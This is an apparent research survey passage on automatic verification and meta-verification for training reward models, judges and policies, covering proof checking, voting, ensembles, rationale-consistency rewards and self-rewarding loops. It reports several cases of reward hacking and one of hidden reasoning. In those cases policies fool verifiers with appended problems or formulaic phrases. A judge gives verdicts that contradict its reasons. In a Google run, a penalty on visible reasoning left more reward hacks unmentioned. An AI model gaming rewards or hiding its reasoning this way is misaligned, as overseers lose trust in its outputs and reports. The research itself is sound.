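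Nie and colleagues also tested the assumption that checking a stated fault is easier than judging a proof. They used AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On FirstProof-Eval, AUROC was 0.68 for judging whole proofs and 0.90 for checking individual proposed errors. This supports the assumption reasonably well, but the two figures come from different sets of items, and some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss.

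Nie and colleagues say that on Hard2Verify the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the error search. About 15% of the invalid proofs therefore got through because the search had proposed no serious error in them, and a better validator could not have caught these. Splitting proofs more finely helped, but most of the gain came from the first two rounds.

The Putnam100 results warrant some caution because all the valid proofs are official solutions and all the invalid ones are model-written, so differences in style could help a verifier tell them apart.

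To train the validator, Nie and colleagues labelled proposed errors automatically. A model with access to the reference answer judged each error in an invalid proof five times, and they kept the error as a positive example only if the model rated it serious at least three times. Skipping this step lowered the rejection rates by 4.8, 0.6 and 2.3 points on the three benchmarks. So confirming errors before using them as labels helps, at least when the checker has a reference answer, which Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier did not have.

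Human work was still needed to label the test sets and set the threshold for rejection. The table uses the best threshold for each test set, which overstates how well all the methods perform. When Nie and colleagues instead set the threshold using 100 other proofs known to be valid, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam100 proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones. The researchers also found errors in the human labels when they re-examined Hard2Verify, where five of the 42 solutions that experts had marked as valid were invalid.

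### How often the labels match human ones

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of audit that DeepSeekMath-V2 lacks. Three models judged each proof, one of them three times, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five judgments agreed. They then divided the data into slices, each with a single problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. People checked a sample from each slice in three rounds, with the required agreement rising from 75% to 80% and then 90%. The researchers dropped any slice that failed a round.

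Only 18 of the 30 slices passed. In the other 12, five unanimous judgments were not reliable enough, which is a strong reason to keep some human checks even when models agree. Labels in the accepted slices matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose the slices for their high agreement.

The audit took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more to label the roughly 20,000 training proofs by hand. The largest verifier trained on them reached 82.4% accuracy on 238 proofs labelled by people, up from 72.5% before training. But requiring unanimity removes many of the proofs that models find hard to judge, which are the ones Shao and colleagues most wanted to label.

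### Votes on every step

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) applied repeated checking to the individual steps of mathematical solutions to train process reward models, which are verifiers that grade each step instead of only the final answer. A small model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger one, Qwen3-32B, checked them without seeing the correct answers.

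In the method that worked best, the larger model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The researchers then picked one of the 16 verifications that matched the majority on every step and used it as a training example. In another method, the model wrote one verification, criticised it, and merged the two into a corrected version. Unlike the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, this critic also looked for errors the first verification had missed.

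The table shows how verifiers trained on each kind of label scored on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. One version of the verifier gives only judgments, and the other writes its reasons first.

| Source of the training labels | Judgments only | With reasons |
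|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, criticised and merged | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 verifications, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same, then criticised and merged | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 verifications, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One verification with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on steps even beat giving the checker the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker that knows the answer tends to mark bad steps as correct when the solution's final answer is right, and good steps as wrong when it isn't. The evidence for the critique is weaker. The critique improved on a single verification, but adding it after a vote helped one version of the verifier slightly and hurt the other. The comparison is also uneven, because the critique method ran the model three times per solution and voting ran it 16 times.

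The researchers trained these verifiers without human labels. To check the automatic labels, they labelled 75 solutions (788 steps) themselves without seeing those labels. Step voting matched the researchers' labels on 89% of steps, and a single verification matched them on 76%. Even at 89%, the two sets of labels differ on slightly more than one step per solution on average.

The verifiers' verdicts also worked as a training reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on verdicts from the version with reasons averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when an answer key supplied the reward and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Some of these benchmarks are small, but the lead was about the same when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem. Training on verdicts from the version without reasons produced an average of only 44.1%, even though that version scored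 higher on ProcessBench, so a verifier's benchmark accuracy is an imperfect guide to its value in training.

These results depended on how the researchers used the votes. When they rewarded the policy directly for matching the majority answer among its own 16 solutions, training collapsed after about 150 steps, because the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The policy also learned to exploit the trained verifiers by appending an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the verifier gave it full marks for that problem until the researchers added strict format rules.

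### Combining many weak verifiers

Using several models is an obvious remedy if one model repeats its own mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 open reward models and judges in a system called Weaver. These verifiers varied widely in accuracy, so a plain average gave bad ones too much influence. Learning a weight for each verifier from a fully labelled dataset improved on the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but this advantage disappeared when only 1% of the data was labelled.

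Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Verifiers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, though nobody knows this, and each errs equally often on good and bad answers. If their errors are independent, A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Each of these numbers is the product of the two verifiers' values of (2 × accuracy − 1). So for A,

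(2 × accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

which gives an accuracy of 90% without a single label, as long as A is better than chance. Weaver drops the assumption that errors are equally common on good and bad answers. In exchange it needs an estimate of how many answers are correct, which comes from labels on about 1% of the test data, or five to ten examples.

The method still assumes that verifiers err independently, and it can fail badly if they don't. Suppose A and B are each right only 60% of the time but always make the same mistakes, while C is independent and right 80% of the time. The same arithmetic then gives estimated accuracies of 100% for A and B and 56% for C. With 33 verifiers, one such pair would do less harm, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attributed to shared biases on hard examples.

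Weaver had to choose the best of 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written to each question on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer, 72.2% for taking the most common answer and 69.1% for using a plain average of the ten top-ranked reward models. Perfect selection would have achieved 91.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 86.7% with one answer per question. Weaver performed poorly on a harder set of contest questions, where few of the answers were correct.

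This result relied on more human work than labelling five to ten examples, because reward models usually depend on human preference labels that other developers paid for earlier. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the method to select answers and to train a small copy of the ensemble that takes less compute to run. They left labelling preference data for RLHF to future work.

Language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, however many of them vote, so a different kind of checker could be more useful than another model. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language, to label 152,000 steps in 10,634 ordinary-language proofs without human annotation. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels matched 74.7% of the step labels in 200 held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for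 the same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. It also did better on three of four outside benchmarks, which are a fairer comparison because their labels did not come from LeanPRM. The method works only where a formal checker exists, and most preference data has none.

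## Checking the reasons behind a preference judgment

Most preference judgments cannot be checked step by step like a mathematical proof. When someone prefers one advertisement to another, there is only a label and no answer key. But a judge gives reasons for its preference, and the people who labelled the pair sometimes did too. Several groups now do meta-verification by comparing the two sets of reasons.

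### Why a correct preference proves little

A judge that guesses which of two answers is better will be right half the time, whereas a model that guesses the final number in a mathematics problem will almost always be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this makes correct verdicts a noisy signal for training judges. If a judge finds the real difference between the answers in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses.

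Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judge models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3, an open set of preference pairs whose annotators explained their choices. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for the 7-billion-parameter judge RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

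A critique counts as "flawed" here if it did not match what the annotators wrote, even if it was not false. In one example, a judge called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the better-structured one. The annotator preferred the same account, but did so because the other contained historical errors.

### Splitting reasons into points

Another Alibaba team turned this comparison into a metric called rationale consistency. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute it with a framework called MetaJudge in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

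GPT-5 first splits the annotators' comments on a pair of answers into single points. It keeps specific criticisms that the text supports, and discards general praise, repetition and statements on which the annotators contradict each other. The team kept only pairs with three to seven points. This left 1,000 pairs from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, with an average of 4.4 points each. The team read 93 of the lists of points and found them faithful to the original comments.

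The judge under test lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. A matching model compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A reason that calls an answer illogical without saying where gets 0. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad complaint cannot collect credit for several. If S is the highest total score that any such matching achieves for a pair, then

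rationale consistency = average over all pairs of (S / number of human reasons)

In one of the team's examples, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit" of 100. The experts, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini all preferred answer B, but their reasons were very different.

| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
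|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters, and B stays under | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |

Both models score 1 out of 1 for the verdict, but o3 has a rationale consistency of 0.75 and o3-mini has 0. The reasons o3-mini gave for preferring B included the emoji and the "Under 100 Characters" label on B's advertisements, which it cited without a character count.

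The same gap appeared across the whole benchmark, where o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at similar accuracy. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. All 19 date from early 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### What a low score means

A score of 0.4 means that a judge listing a fixed number of reasons (five, for instance) found about 40% of the reasons the human annotators gave. It does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong, because a true reason that the annotators left out adds nothing to the score.

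In another of the team's examples, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The original comments included a correction that the man's first name was really Douglas, but the splitting step dropped it because it did not criticise either answer. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it gave four reasons, one of which was that an answer turned to Geoffrey Howe and ignored Douglas Hurd. This was a sensible point, since Hurd served in Thatcher's cabinet, but it matched nothing on the list.

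The 0.4 figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert finds independently. It could be poor or fairly close to what people manage.

The score seems stable. Two different matching models, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, gave almost identical results (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges was also similar on a set of creative-writing pairs with different annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85. These checks reduce the concern about noise, but they only compare models with models, and two matching models could be too generous in the same places. Having people match a sample of the lists would test that.

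### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

To train judges, Binghai Wang and colleagues turned the matches into a reward:

reward = verdict × average precision of the reasons

The verdict factor is 1 if the judge prefers the same answer as the annotators and 0 otherwise. Average precision, a measure from search engine research, gives more credit when the matching reasons are near the top of the list. At each matching reason, it calculates the share of reasons up to that point that match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons.

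Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge lists five, three of which match. If the matches are in first, second and fourth place, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. If they are in the last three places, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. Rationale consistency is 0.75 in both cases.

As in DeepSeekMath-V2, a right verdict with worthless reasons receives no reward. Missed faults don't affect the meta factor there, but here every missed reason lowers the judge's reward. An invented reason lowers it only if a matching reason comes later in the list. Because the team set no limit on the number of reasons during training, a judge can gain by adding speculative complaints at the end in case one matches.

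A judge can also lose reward for raising a point that annotators left out. If a judge in training had given GPT-5's four reasons about Thatcher, with the unmatched point about Hurd in second place, its reward would have dropped from 1 to 0.81. Training on this reward teaches a judge to find what annotators mention, which is usually but not always what is wrong.

The team also tried rewarding only the reasons. That reward did not depend on the verdict, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. This is a form of reward hacking, so the reward needs to keep the verdict factor.

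### Effects on the judge and the policy

The team trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, changing only the reward. They tested the resulting judges on RM-Bench, whose answers contain subtle errors and misleading differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
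|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

This is a clean comparison, and the gains on JudgeBench are large but uneven. The 30B judge's accuracy on JudgeBench's code questions rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, but its accuracy on mathematics questions did not improve in either benchmark. This may be because a judge can often settle a mathematics question by working out the answer, so it already learns most of what it needs from a reward for the verdict.

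The team then tested whether a better judge trains a better policy. They used each 30B judge as the reward for the same starting model and compared the results on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark graded by another language model. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the judge trained only on verdicts, a difference well outside the reported margins of error. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins. Binghai Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain constraints, such as required elements or a word limit, and that a judge trained only on verdicts is easier to fool about whether a response meets them. People did not grade these outputs, so the result depends on how easily the benchmark's own judge can be fooled in the same way.

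The most striking result concerns what training on verdicts alone did to the judge's reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| One-sided praise (% of reasons) | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

One-sided praise means praising one answer without comparing it with the other. Under the verdict-only reward, it grew to more than three-fifths of all reasons. The judge also shifted from citing specific evidence to making remarks like "the code has a logical error", which do not say where the error is. The two training runs earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts, so a developer who watched only verdict accuracy during training would have seen no sign that the reasons were getting worse.

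The drop to 0.05% is less impressive than it looks because the human lists contain only criticisms. Praise had almost no chance of matching them, so training pushed the judge to drop it. The creative-writing row better shows what carries over to new material. There, the reward for reasons mostly prevented a decline, and the judge performed about as well as it had at the start.

### How much human writing the method needs

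HelpSteer3's annotators had already written their reasons, so the training needed no new labels. Binghai Wang and colleagues argue that future annotators would have little extra work beyond listing their reasons as separate points. They also note earlier findings that annotators are more careful when asked for reasons. Reasons may also make each label more useful for training. Wang and colleagues' 30B judge averaged 84.6% on the two benchmarks, slightly above the 83.4% of GRAM-R², a judge trained on over a million preference and reasoning examples.

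The team says human annotation will still be necessary for the foreseeable future, because even the strongest models it tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

The creative-writing set did need new human work, with three annotators assessing each of 350 items. The team dropped 143 items (41%), including every item on which the annotators disagreed. This seems to conflict with an appendix, which says that review settled the disagreements. A shared list of reasons makes most sense for the 207 items that remain. How to treat the others depends partly on whose preferences should count.

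Most preference datasets contain labels without reasons, so an obvious shortcut is to have a model decide whether a critique is sound without comparing it to human reasons. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tried this on 49 critiques that they had marked as correct or incorrect by hand. They compared it with a second method, in which the model measures how far the critique overlaps with the annotators' main points. The overlap score, F1, falls when the critique misses human points or adds others. The figures are percentages of the 49 critiques that each method classified correctly.

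| Checking model | Asked directly | Compared with human points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5 | 73.5 |

These differences are large enough to be meaningful, even though a single critique changes a score by two points. Without the human reasons, two of the three models did no better than chance. All three models are old, and a current one would probably do better when asked directly. Even so, the result suggests that checking a stated reason is much harder for a preference than for a proof, because a criticism's importance depends partly on what people care about.

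Zongqi Wang and colleagues built on this with RM-NLHF, which uses human reasons for some pairs and predicts the reward for the rest. On pairs with human critiques, the judge receives 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the overlap is above 0.5. A lucky guess therefore still gets at least half of the maximum, whereas under Binghai Wang and colleagues' reward it could get nothing. Zongqi Wang and colleagues avoided a reward based only on the share of human points found because it tended to cause reward hacking.

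They then trained a reward model, MetaRM, to predict this reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM can score critiques on pairs that have only a preference label. The judge's critiques change as the judge learns, so the researchers kept updating MetaRM on the pairs with human critiques, which work as anchor labels. They report that this performed about as well as having human critiques for all the training data.

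*Step 3.5 Flash*, a February 2026 report on a general-purpose model from the company StepFun, also uses the name MetaRM for the verifier that checks the judge's logic. The verifier reportedly brought modest gains of between 0.5 and 3%.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third system with nearly the same name, a "meta RM" that DeepSeek developed about seven months before DeepSeekMath-V2. It filters a judge's output and has no part in the judge's training. The judge writes principles suited to the prompt, uses them to criticise the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. It does this many times, and the meta RM rates every attempt. Only the scores from the better-rated half count towards the total. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks.

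| Attempts by the judge | All attempts counted | Better half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Eight filtered attempts beat 32 unfiltered ones, so the filter saves a lot of computation. Using only the best-rated of 32 attempts gave 71.5, which suggests that the meta RM is better at removing poor judgments than at picking the best one.

The meta RM needs no human-written reasons, but it does not really check reasons either. In its training data, an attempt counted as good if it gave the highest score to the answer that the existing preference labels marked as best, even if it did so because of a false criticism. The meta RM learned to predict from the text whether a verdict is right, which is useful for filtering but does not solve the problem of lucky guesses. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping people involved.

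### Do the stated reasons drive the decision?

All methods that reward reasons face the same objection. A judge might choose an answer on some other basis and then write the reasons that annotators would have given. Training would then improve the explanation without changing the decision. Binghai Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models' written reasoning often justifies a decision after the fact.

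The researchers' failed experiment gives some support to the objection. When they rewarded the judge only for its reasons, its verdicts contradicted those reasons, so a judge can evidently learn to write the right reasons without basing its verdicts on them. Adding the verdict to the reward makes the two agree more often, but this does not show that one causes the other.

The best reply is that the verdicts improved as well. RM-Bench and JudgeBench score only which answer the judge prefers, and accuracy on JudgeBench was six to nine points higher than with the verdict-only reward, so training must have changed something about how the judge decides. This does not show that the listed reasons produce the verdict, because a judge that has learned to check character limits may both list better reasons and choose better answers. A more direct test would be to delete or reverse a reason in the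 judge's list and see whether the verdict changes, but none of the results above comes from such a test.

Training can make a model's stated reasons differ from its real ones, as happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking,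 unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

This is only an analogy, because Google's model was a policy doing tasks and could avoid the penalty by keeping quiet. Under Binghai Wang and colleagues' reward, a judge that names no faults earns nothing. It has to name specific faults that annotators also found, which is hard to do consistently without looking for them.

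The reward also discourages the judge from stating bad reasons. If a judge tends to prefer longer answers, listing length as a reason would match no human reason and could lower its reward, so it does better to leave length out, whether or not length still affects its choice. Reasons that mention only style became less common when the team rewarded reasons as well as verdicts, but that alone cannot show whether the judge stopped relying on style or just stopped mentioning it. RM-Bench, which is designed to expose style bias, gives a partial answer. On its chat questions, the 30B judge scored 74.9% with the combined reward and 68.7% with the verdict-only reward, so it probably did come to rely at least somewhat less on style.

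## Models that judge their own judgments without new human labels

A model can judge its own answers, check its own judgments, and train on the results, which is cheaper than collecting written reasons from annotators. This closed loop uses no new human labels after the start.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes the first half of such a loop. One model wrote answers and scored them, and the developers trained it with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The improved model then repeated the process. Its answers and scoring both improved over the rounds, though the developers expected the gains to level off in practice.

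In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that the gains levelled off because training rewarded the model for better answers but never for better judgments. They added a step that trains the judge as well, about a year before DeepSeekMath-V2.

### One model in three roles

The same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct at the start, plays all three roles.

- As the actor, it writes seven answers to each prompt.
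- As the judge, it scores each answer 11 times on a five-point rubric, giving reasons. The average is the answer's score.
- As the meta-judge, it reads two judgments of the same answer and decides which one applies the rubric more accurately.

The actor learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Judges tend to favour long answers, so Wu and colleagues treat answers with similar scores as equally good and prefer the shortest. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8, the worst scores 3.8, and the tolerance is 40% of that range. The preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2.

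The judge learns from pairs of judgments. For each prompt, the researchers pick the answer whose 11 scores vary the most, since its judgments are least certain. The meta-judge compares every pair of those judgments twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models are often biased towards whichever text comes first. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so this takes 110 comparisons.

The researchers also weight wins to offset a preference for one position. If the judgment shown first wins 60% of the time, a win for the first judgment counts as 0.4 and a win for the second counts as 0.6. They then fit an Elo score to each judgment, using the Bradley-Terry formula with judgments in place of answers.

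The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores become a preference pair for DPO. The meta-judge also favoured long judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgment exceeded a length limit.

### Better answers from much the same judge

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below are corrected for answer length. The last two columns show how often the judge agreed with people's rankings of 580 answers from the Open Assistant dataset. All figures are percentages.

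| Stage | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Human agreement, self-rewarding | Human agreement, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9 | 22.9 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| After fine-tuning on human rankings | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Iteration 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| Iteration 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| Iteration 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
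| Iteration 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

The rise from 22.9% to 39.4% is large for a model of this size. But the judge's agreement with people peaked after the second iteration and then fell back to about where it began. Wu and colleagues think it fell because the judge was learning from the model's own answers, which had become less like the human-written ones in the test. They may be right, but there is still no evidence from human judgments that the final judge was better than the original.

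The researchers also measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 on pairs the judge had picked as the best and worst of the original model's answers. With ties excluded, agreement rose from 61.0% to 79.3% for the judge trained on judgments. The self-rewarding judge, which had no such training, reached 78.4%, so by the end the extra step had made little difference on this measure.

The meta-judge's contribution to the final lead over self-rewarding, 39.4% against 35.5%, is also hard to determine. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two iterations. The lead was 2.3 points after the second iteration, 0.6 after the third and about 4 after the fourth, so most of the final lead appeared two rounds after judge training had stopped. In that last round, the two methods used the same length control with different tolerances, but the other tolerances tried for self-rewarding did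 not close the gap. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, with overlapping margins of error.

Judge training was stopped because it made the meta-judge more biased and the judge too generous. The meta-judge had the same kinds of bias as the judge. At first, it preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time, and after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. When two judgments gave the same score, its preference for the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

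Before the loop began, people wrote the rubric, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on human rankings of answers to teach it to judge. The four iterations used 20,000 prompts that another model had generated.

### Rewarding a "yes"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use a simpler loop. An evaluator model reads a problem and a solution, followed by a question that fits every problem in the dataset, such as "Is the answer correct?" They call this a meta-question because it is so general. The evaluator checks answers and not other judgments, so it is a verifier and not a meta-verifier in the sense used here. With one evaluator and one question,

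reward = log(probability that the evaluator answers "yes")

The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives −0.11, 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.1 gives −2.30. With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum of these logarithms, and people choose the weights. Training resembles GRPO with six answers per problem, but it does not divide by the standard deviation.

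Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using the current version of the model as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely matching a run that used the answer key. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the evaluator worked about equally well.

The choice of question also makes it possible to reward things that an answer key cannot check. In one experiment, models received the true answer with each problem during training and a random answer at test time. Models trained with the answer key, or with the question "Is the answer correct?", tended to argue for whatever answer they were given. Another model, trained with a question about whether the solution leads logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one, got more than 80% of the problems right despite the false hints.

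In a further test, Rentschler and Roberts took an ordinary reward for matching reference answers and added a question about whether the supplied text supports the answer. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on 300 questions whose texts contradict well-known facts, but fell from 62.1% to 57.0% on the reading tests that the model had trained for. The extra question therefore shifted the model's strengths more than it improved the model overall.

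### Collapse, and the 1% anchor

Rentschler and Roberts continued the GSM8K training well after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made the evaluator more likely to answer "yes".

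They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy had learned phrases that earned high rewards from most of the evaluators, which is further evidence that different language models share weaknesses.

Showing the evaluator the true answer worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluations included the true answer, called an anchor label. It declined only slightly at 1%, where the developer needs anchor labels for just one problem in a hundred.

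Rentschler and Roberts suggest that 1% of the evaluations can outweigh the other 99% because the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The reward formula may also explain it, though they don't test this. Suppose the policy has learned to fool the evaluator, so that every solution to an ordinary problem gets a "yes" probability of 0.98 or 0.99. The rewards then differ by only 0.01, and the policy learns almost nothing from those solutions. If the evaluator is given the true answer, a right solution might get a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference in reward of 4.6. One such problem could therefore affect the policy more than a hundred ordinary ones would.

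If this explanation is correct, the 1% figure depends on leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO would rescale both groups to about the same size, and the anchored problems would lose most of their advantage. The experiment also covers only one model on easy problems with numerical answers, so the 1% figure may not hold for other kinds of training.

### Why agreement with itself runs out

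He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether such collapses are general. They studied rewards that come entirely from a model's own outputs, either its confidence in an answer or the agreement among its answers. The study does not cover judges that score open-ended answers, as in Meta-Rewarding.

Majority voting is the easiest case to analyse. The policy answers a problem many times, and each solution with the most common answer earns a reward of 1. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by exp(1/β) and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1.

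Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. The table shows three full updates with β = 1, each starting from the result of the last.

| Update | Most common wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

Real training steps move the policy in the same direction, but only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up always giving the initial majority answer, right or wrong, provided that this answer stays the majority answer and each update increases its share. The same arithmetic would have raised the right answer to 93% if it had started at 40%.

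Early in training, most rewards can be correct even when most majority answers are wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a run in which 37% of the majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a policy gives ten wrong answers to a hard problem and only two of them match. Voting wrongly rewards those two but correctly gives nothing to the other eight. As the policy converges on the wrong majority answer, voting wrongly rewards more of its solutions.

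He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five such rewards. Each run improved at first and then got worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers the probability. Rewards for low uncertainty led to repetition. Runs that used voting or one of the confidence measures degraded more slowly, but even the most stable settings the researchers found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

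They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. In one run on 32 problems, nearly all of the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved on two other benchmarks, so it cannot have learned correct answers from those rewards. Sharpening a model's preferences on some problems seems to carry over to others, and it helps where the model already leans towards the right answer. Rentschler and Roberts cite an earlier explanation that early gains come from learning the expected output format. This may also account for part of the quick rise on GSM8K, though they did not separate the two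 effects.

He and colleagues use the collapse to predict which base models will gain most from later training with true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more, and this test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point at which less than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and measuring that requires an answer key.

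Average accuracy can also hide a narrowing in the range of problems a model can solve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of voting in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Votes propose, proofs decide

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a majority vote, but only to choose which answer to check. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem. One outside model translates the problem and the most common answer into a formal statement, a second checks whether the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement in Lean. If a proof succeeds, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

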